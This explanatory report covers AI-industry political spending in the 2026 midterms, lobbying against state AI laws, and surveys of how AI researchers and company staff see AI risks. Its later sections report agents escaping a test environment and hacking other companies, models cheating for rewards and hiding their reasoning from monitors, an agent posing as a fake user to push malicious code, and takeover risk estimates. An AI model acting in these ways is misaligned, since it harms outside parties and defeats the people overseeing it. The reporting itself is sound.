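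Earlier pledges by billionaires have a poor record. Ellison, Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman all signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or at death. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, found that most of the original American signers who were still billionaires had become much richer since 2010, and that only one living couple had already kept the promise. The others have until they die, so it is too early to say that they have broken it.

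OpenAI has made a firmer commitment through its foundation, which already owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $221 billion at the March valuation. The foundation is legally a charity, and state attorneys general can take it to court if it misuses its money. It has promised to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. Critics of the 2025 restructuring see the stake as a loss, because the nonprofit was previously entitled to all profits above a cap on investors' returns.

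Donors also control how their charitable money is spent, which Winters would still count as an oligarch's power. Anthropic's founders would keep their votes even if they gave away their shares.

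## What has the industry spent on politics, and what did it get?

People and firms with money in AI spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, while AI companies have paid the public little of what they offered. Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the candidates they backed in close November races lost. The industry's biggest political success, President Trump's order against state AI laws, came in December 2025, before the super PACs had spent much of that money.

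### How a super PAC works

In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate's own campaign at most $3,500 per election but could give a super PAC $25 million. The difference dates from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that the government could not limit what companies and unions spend independently on elections, and a lower court then lifted the limits on gifts to groups that only spend independently. To accept unlimited gifts, a super PAC may not give money to candidates or plan its advertising with them.

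A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. But a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret, and both of the main AI networks include such a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the largest network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks the disclosure rules.

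Voters may not notice that the money has anything to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that at least seven congressional candidates in Texas got a total of more than $2.8 million from AI-linked super PACs with names like Jobs and Democracy PAC. An advertisement for one candidate, a former lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, never mentioned AI.

### Leading the Future, Meta and Public First

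Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its founders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, worked for both groups.

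Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). NOTUS lists the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity among the other main donors.

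The network announced in April 2026 that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its three super PACs had reported raising $75.8 million by the summer, according to *Networks*, Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed. The larger figure includes money raised by affiliated nonprofits and may include pledges not yet paid.

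OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC, Brockman donates personally, and it does not direct Leading the Future (OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026)). Its critics rarely accept the distinction, because the money comes from the company's president and one of its investors.

Meta spends its own money, mainly on state elections, because states have written most of the AI rules that companies must now follow. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that tracks federal and state filings, counted four Meta committees. Two, with $45 million and $20 million, were still inactive in June, while the other two had spent $1.9 million on races in Texas and Illinois. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to defeat any attempt by Meta's other shareholders to stop the spending.

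Public First, the second-largest network, was set up to oppose Leading the Future and supports stricter AI rules. Its main funder is Anthropic, which has given at least $20 million to the network's nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The nonprofit can still use that money for its other work and spend more of its remaining money on elections.

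Critics of Public First suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. Quartz reported that Leading the Future called its rival "Sam Bankman-Fried 2.0", a reference to the jailed cryptocurrency executive who had also given money to AI safety causes.

Bernie Sanders wrote in April 2026 that the industry had already spent more than $185 million to keep government from acting. But in late June, Fortune (2026) put total spending by AI super PACs at just over $50 million, and more than half of it came from groups that favor regulation. Sanders was probably counting money that the networks had raised or set aside.

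### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, Leading the Future made him its main target.

One of the network's first advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities. Bores says he left the company because of that work. City & State New York (2026) reported that he sent the network a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026 accusing it of false statements, but the network did not back down. The advertisement was aimed at Democrats who dislike Trump's immigration policy, although the network's donors include a co-founder of Palantir and Andreessen, a Trump supporter. Bores called his attackers "Trump mega-donors".

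By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the June primary, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him. Another committee, funded partly by an Anthropic researcher, spent $1.8 million supporting only Bores. Our Revolution, a group Sanders founded, also supported Bores, which put it on the same side as Anthropic. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

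Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who was backed by the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety rules, argued that the backlash against Leading the Future had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Calvin also noticed that the network did not celebrate. Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

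The $8.1 million is hard to credit with the result, because Bores's supporters spent almost twice as much. The group also gained little in policy, since Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. Leading the Future may have cared more about the effect on other politicians. In The Nation (2026), Bores presented his race as a test of whether politicians could regulate AI at all. The spending might discourage other legislators from taking up the subject, or encourage those who noticed how well known Bores had become. Bores later said that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

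### What happened in November

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count, but were much more cautious afterward. As of October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

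The table lists the main November races in which AI groups had spent money, in the primary or afterward. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

| Race | AI money | Source of the money | Result |
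|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and a pro-data-center group | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Colorado, 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary; $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | You Can Push Back; Public First | Rutinel won |
| Florida, 25th District | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R); $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Public First; Leading the Future | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
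| North Carolina, 1st District | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (R); $509,000 for her in the primary | Guardrails Alliance; Leading the Future | Buckhout lost |
| Michigan, Senate | just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Public First | Marques lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
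| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Marshall lost |

Ten of the eleven Republicans in the table lost, regardless of which side of the AI dispute had supported or opposed them. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night, so much of the industry's poor result came from Republicans doing badly overall. Public First did only slightly better than Leading the Future when it backed Republicans. Ricketts won, but Singer and Marques lost, and so did all three Republicans in the table whom Leading the Future had supported. In Florida, Public First outspent Leading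 the Future by more than three to one and lost.

Headlines about a $250 million defeat for "crypto and AI" also lump together two very different sums. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. No AI group lost nearly that much in November.

### Why a high win rate proves little

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) grouped those races by how close forecasters expected them to be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing sides. White calls Fairshake's tactic "back the winners", in which a super PAC spreads small sums among candidates who are going to win anyway, which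 rewards its friends and makes it look powerful.

Leading the Future did much the same after June, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

Direct gifts to campaigns follow the same pattern. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 20 candidates who received money from AI companies and executives but no help from super PACs. Eleven won in November, all in races that forecasters had rated likely or solid for the winner's party. The winners include the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and Ro Khanna, Sanders's ally on AI, who got $97,367. Some of the donors probably live in Khanna's district, and the gifts have not stopped him from attacking billionaires.

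Even a victory in a close race would not show that an advertisement caused it, and experiments usually find that advertisements have small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, showing randomly chosen people different advertisements. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and estimated that its average persuasive effect in general elections was zero.

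Money can sway primaries more than general elections because primary voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries. John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw likewise found that television advertising matters more in lower-level races than in presidential ones. The AI networks therefore had good reason to spend most of their money before June. White's *Election results* recorded on election night that AI and crypto spenders had achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but that count again includes many candidates who were already favored to win.

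Heavy spending can fail in primaries too. AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries in March 2026 and mostly lost (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*). In New York City's 2025 primaries, outside groups spent $46 million and lost most of the competitive races (Citizens Union 2025).

A donor can still get something from a politician who would have won anyway. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members. Senior officials took part more than three times as often when the group described the visitors as donors. This is good evidence that donating helps people get meetings with senior officials, but it does not show that the meetings change votes.

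Fear may matter more than either. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, told The New Republic (*Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act*) that few Democrats spoke out about AI because the industry had made it known that "they're coming after you". This claim is hard to test because nobody can count the bills that legislators never wrote. But it fits how Fairshake acted after 2024, when its leaders took credit for ending Brown's career. Brown has since returned, which gives politicians less reason to be afraid.

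### Lobbying and the campaign against state laws

Lobbying costs less than elections and attracts less attention. In disclosures to Congress, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Nvidia nearly $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta has long been among the largest corporate lobbyists, and its total covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety. The other three increased their spending sharply from 2024, when OpenAI spent $1.8 million, Anthropic about $720,000 and Nvidia about $640,000. Nvidia's increase came in the year it persuaded Trump to reopen chip sales to China.

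Much of the industry wanted federal preemption of state AI laws above all. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testing. After House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state regulation, its supporters in the Senate tried to save it by shortening it to five years and exempting some laws on children's safety. That deal collapsed, the Senate then removed the ban, and an attempt to add preemption to the defense bill failed in December.

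Trump's executive order followed within days. In it, he threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. He also asked officials to draft a federal law, which he said should leave alone state rules on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. When he signed the order, Trump said America had to be unified like China, where only President Xi has a vote. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) says the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. That is too strong, since New York still enacted the RAISE Act later that month.

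Leading the Future's money probably did not buy the order. Two months earlier, a person familiar with Trump's thinking had called the group's hiring of Vlasto "a slap in the face", according to *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Brockman and his wife, however, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's own super PAC, in September 2025. Trump also had other reasons to act, since David Sacks favored preemption and Trump himself had called for a single federal standard that summer. The gift may have bought the order, but it is just as plausible that Brockman was supporting a president who already agreed with him.

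Companies can benefit from lobbying without winning an election or blocking a bill, as they did with New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After months of industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The fines are small either way for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but lobbying for the change cost far less than the race against Bores.

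Congress has still not passed a preemption law. The Democrats who take control in January are unlikely to override state laws without demanding strict federal rules in exchange, so the midterms probably made Leading the Future's main goal harder to reach.

### Did the money become a liability?

The clearest case is South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and used the AI money against her. Andrews won in a state that had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998. The nickname worked partly because it linked the donations to a local complaint. On the same night, voters around the country rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported.

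Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races. The ballot measures are more direct evidence for this than the candidates' results, because voters were deciding on data centers alone. Andrews also ran in a very good year for her party, so she might have won without her slogan.

Taking the money did not hurt other candidates. In June, the progressive group Demand Progress set up a website showing voters which candidates had benefited from Leading the Future (Prager, 2026). Ritchie Torres, a Bronx Democrat, got about $2.8 million from AI and cryptocurrency groups in his primary and won easily in November. Attacking a candidate's donors probably works only in a close race, when the opponent has enough money to publicize the attack.

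The groups seem to have become wary. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some groups still tried to turn attention to the industry's critics. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that praised AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The candidate it backed lost a Senate seat that Republicans had held for more than a century.

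Billionaires generally did poorly on election night. The candidate Musk backed in Texas lost, and Vivek Ramaswamy, a billionaire who had spent heavily on his own campaign, lost the race for governor of Ohio. But Gioino (2026) also noted in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that California's proposed wealth tax was trailing in the count. Winters's theory predicts that the rich will fight hardest over such a measure.

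### How the industry defends its spending

Leading the Future argues that a company cannot sensibly obey fifty different sets of rules. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, although most did not pass and many had nothing to do with the companies that build advanced models. A single standard would be simpler, and supporters of strict rules could accept a strict one, so the dispute is over whether Congress would replace the state laws with anything.

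The second argument is about China. At the launch, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, warned that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI". Altman made the same argument to senators in 2025. Neither version shows which state laws would cause America to lose its lead.

Brockman also told Wired that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo. He maintains that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". People who think a campaign against their industry is mistaken have every right to answer it. Leading the Future also faced well-funded opponents. By late June, groups that favored regulation had spent nearly $28 million on elections, while groups that wanted lighter rules had spent $22 million.

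The advertisements are the weak point in this defense. Cryptocurrency groups avoid discussing cryptocurrency in theirs, as Semafor's *The year tech started losing* observed, and AI groups have often avoided discussing AI. Voters could not learn from an advertisement about Bores's old job at Palantir why fifty sets of rules would be a problem, or what Leading the Future wanted Congress to do.

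## Do people who work on AI share the public's fears?

People who work on AI share some of the public's fears, but how much they share varies by group. Published researchers worry about misinformation and crime about as much as the public does, but they are much more hopeful overall and much less worried about jobs. During 2026, employees of the leading AI companies have warned more and more loudly that they may lose control of their own systems. Nobody appears to have published a proper survey of those employees, so it is unclear how many agree.

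### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers to the field's main online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. The response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, but the team analyzed answers from 4,260 people, about 4 percent of those invited. Of these, more than three-quarters worked at universities or research organizations, and 81 percent were men.

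These researchers were far more hopeful than the public. Eighty-seven percent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Nine percent thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 percent of the public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1 percent of the researchers, did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives.

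O'Donovan and colleagues had expected the public and the researchers to disagree just as much about the harms, but the two groups mostly agreed. When asked to pick from a list, both put disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime at the top. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

The team also asked researchers to describe their biggest worry in their own words, and 3,718 answered. About 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent jobs. Four percent named the concentration of power. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

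That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The team also sorted the answers into about 50 narrow categories, which makes each fear look small. It counted "alignment and control" (4 percent), "advanced AI" (2 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) separately from existential risk. Together the four could make up as much as 10 percent of answers, though the true figure is probably lower because some answers fell into more than one category. Adding complaints about technology companies and the profit motive to the concentrated power category would similarly raise its share to as much as 9 percent.

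Researchers' fears also varied with their expectations. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or control, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The rest were five times as likely to worry most about hype.

Researchers at companies differed less from those at universities than one might expect. They were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. They also named hype more often (7 percent against 4) and jobs slightly more often (9 percent against 7), and hardly any mentioned the environment. But 43 percent thought companies should train AI only on work whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 47 percent of academics. On this point, many researchers are closer to Sanders, who calls training without permission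 theft, than to the companies.

The survey's main weakness is its age. Researchers answered before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers and before AI could prove famous theorems. The response rate was also low. People who care about AI's effects on society were probably more likely to reply, and nobody knows whether they are more hopeful or more worried than the rest. The comparison with the public is loose too, since it compares researchers from 92 countries with British people surveyed a year earlier, though O'Donovan and colleagues found no large differences between the answers of researchers in Britain and those elsewhere.

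### Other surveys of experts

The Pew Research Center ran a better comparison at about the same time. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American experts who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences. Only the public sample is representative, because there is no reliable count of AI experts to weight the expert sample against.

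| Share who... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| are highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| are highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
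| are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The pattern resembles the one UCL found. Experts and the public disagree about AI's benefits and about jobs, but agree about misinformation, bias and the need for regulation. Among the experts, 63 percent of the men but 36 percent of the women expected AI to be good for the country. Since most AI researchers are men, the field as a whole looks more optimistic than it would if it employed as many women as men.

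AI researchers share many of the public's worries but are still hopeful. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard found that 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public. Another 21 percent of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4 percent of the public. Most of the optimistic scientists therefore also saw high risks.

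Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, takes its expert figures on jobs, the economy and medicine from Pew's 2024 data, so they do not independently confirm Pew's findings. The report also includes newer data from a Forecasting Research Institute panel, which asks AI experts and members of the public to predict specific developments. Across 68 forecasts, the experts consistently expected faster progress. They thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, while the public's estimate was 10 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. (The full report gives the experts' figure as 80 percent in one place, apparently a misprint.) The public's greater fear of AI therefore does not come from expecting more of the technology. If anything, the public expects less, and many people may not have considered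 how they would feel if the experts' forecasts came true.

The most recent survey is also the weakest. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 academics and industry professionals with 212 members of the public, most of them Europeans, who answered during 2025. Forty-six percent of the practitioners and 83 percent of the public thought AI was having a negative effect on society. The practitioners' figure is five times the share of UCL's researchers who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. This gap isn't good evidence that researchers turned against AI in the intervening year, because the two surveys asked different questions, and Loakman and Lin found their participants through university mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people swap surveys.

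### What company staff have said

The surveys include very few people who build the most advanced models. What those people think has to come from letters, resignations and reporting.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of rival AI companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development.

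The letter had 1,134 signers at the end of its first day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) and 1,324 within a few days (Willison, 2026). They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nearly half worked at Anthropic. A rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, suggests that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

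These numbers are hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing it, yet about a quarter of the first day's signers left their names off. The request was also mild. "They don't want a pause," said Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signers disagree with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race", while a colleague who signed wrote that he was against stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures".

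Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, went much further in early September. After three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he quit with a long post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway, on the theory that any other winner would be less responsible. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post drew more than 110 million views on X.

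Two people still at Anthropic then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he added that present models were not the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both statements.

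Earlier resignations had more varied causes. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards team at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", but he did not say exactly why. That same week Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Hitzig objected to a company making money from people who depend on it, a complaint much closer to Sanders's than to Coxon's.

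On November 24, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources described models that cheat to earn rewards in training and hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. One researcher said that if the models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the danger, and staff feared they would put profit ahead of safety.

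OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security and might hold back again, even at a cost.

Mills's report is good evidence of serious alarm inside both companies. It doesn't show how widespread the alarm is, because "many" could mean a few dozen people or a few thousand. Marks's remark that senior staff worry more seems to conflict with the complaint that executives are out of touch, but both could be true if Marks meant senior researchers rather than the people who run the business.

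### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

People who warn reporters or quit in public are bound to be more worried than their colleagues, since an engineer who thinks the fears are overblown has no reason to call a journalist or resign. Even the July letter mostly measures willingness to sign. The 90 percent of Anthropic's staff who had not signed by the first evening included people who disagreed, people who were busy, and salespeople who may not have thought it was their place to sign.

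But employees also have a financial reason not to voice their fears. They usually own stock in their company, which could fall if their warnings led to strict regulation or frightened customers. When Hubinger and Marks spoke up, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, so their own holdings may have been at stake. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated marketing. It would have been odd marketing to investors, since Hubinger wrote that the company did not know how to make its future product safe.

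Confidentiality terms also keep people quiet. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticize the company or risk losing stock they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and Altman apologized. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise safety concerns in public. California has since passed a law protecting employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it does not free them to describe unreleased models to a newspaper. As a result, almost everything known about those models comes from anonymous sources or from the companies.

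Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company attracts people who already believe AI could be catastrophic. Its staff signed the letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. The difference may reflect whom the companies hire more than what employees learn on the job.

Only an anonymous survey of a random sample of AI company staff could show whether they share the public's fears. The companies could easily run one, and some may have done so privately.

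### Hinton and Christiano

Two of the best-known AI researchers gave warnings in November 2026 at a Toronto lecture series named after Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He compared the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise an adult, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*.

The main speaker was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions on Earth and no person could stop them. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if companies kept developing AI as fast as possible.

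Christiano argues that companies train AI to earn high scores, which is different from training it to want what people want. His example was a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave a difficult task to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person in charge of the code got in its way, the agent created a second account, posed as an ordinary user and tried to persuade that person that the code was reasonable.

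A few days later, Christiano told an interviewer that the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He wanted companies to stop improving their training methods until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months. He admitted that few others held this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

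Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September and sits on its safety committee, though he said he was speaking only for himself. His warning carries extra weight because he used to be one of the calmer voices and because he knows a great deal that the public doesn't. He had long expected AI to advance gradually and researchers to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But his percentages are personal judgments, and the surveys don't suggest that most researchers would give similar ones.

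### Which fears they share

Misuse is the fear that researchers and the public share most clearly, and three surveys with different samples and questions support this. Both groups in the UCL survey put disinformation and cybercrime among their top three harms. Experts in Pew's survey were slightly more concerned about inaccurate information than the public was. In Loakman and Lin's survey, the public and a small group of practitioners both ranked unreliable information as AI's worst effect. Most of the data is two years old, but nothing since then has made misuse look less likely.

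Researchers were much less worried than the public about jobs, at least as of 2024. Even so, about four in ten of Pew's experts expected fewer jobs, and they were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. For example, 62 percent expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. It is unknown whether experts have become more worried since then. The July letter did not mention jobs, but in November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter warning that the company's rush into AI would damage jobs, democracy and the climate.

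AI company leaders publicly disagree about jobs. In May 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labor on a very large scale. Around the same time, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Hinton shares the public's fear of mass job losses. He lists them among AI's main dangers and says large companies are not thinking about what happens after they replace most workers, according to University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*.

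Loss of control divides insiders more than any other fear. Few researchers in UCL's survey ranked it first, but surveys that ask for a probability give a different impression. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something equally severe, and the typical answer was 5 percent. It rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control, as Nolan noted in her article on Coxon. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize a later survey in this series, partly because an organization focused on existential risk ran it and partly because it treated researchers as forecasters. The criticism has some merit, since a number can make vague unease look precise. But the two kinds of survey are compatible if many researchers think a catastrophe is unlikely and wouldn't name it as their main worry, yet still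 think it far more likely than anyone should accept.

Prominent researchers have also publicly expressed this fear. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. It is firmly established that a substantial number of people at the frontier companies, including some very senior ones, now say they could lose control of what they are building, but not whether they are a majority at any company.

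Researchers often share the fear of concentrated power, but they rarely put it first. Most researchers in the UCL survey thought the technology industry had too much say over the direction of AI research, and two-thirds thought the creators of AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did 39 percent of those who worked for companies.

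The evidence on this fear is weaker for staff at frontier companies. Those who talked to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which is a complaint about how executives use their power rather than how much they have. Addressing one fear may also worsen the other. Mills reported that some insiders want companies to keep their most advanced models to themselves and let outsiders use them only through particular products. That might make misuse harder, but only the companies would have full use of the most capable AI, giving their leaders more of the power that Sanders and Bannon object to. Anthropic's spokesperson raised a different objection, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

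## Are the executives' own warnings sincere?

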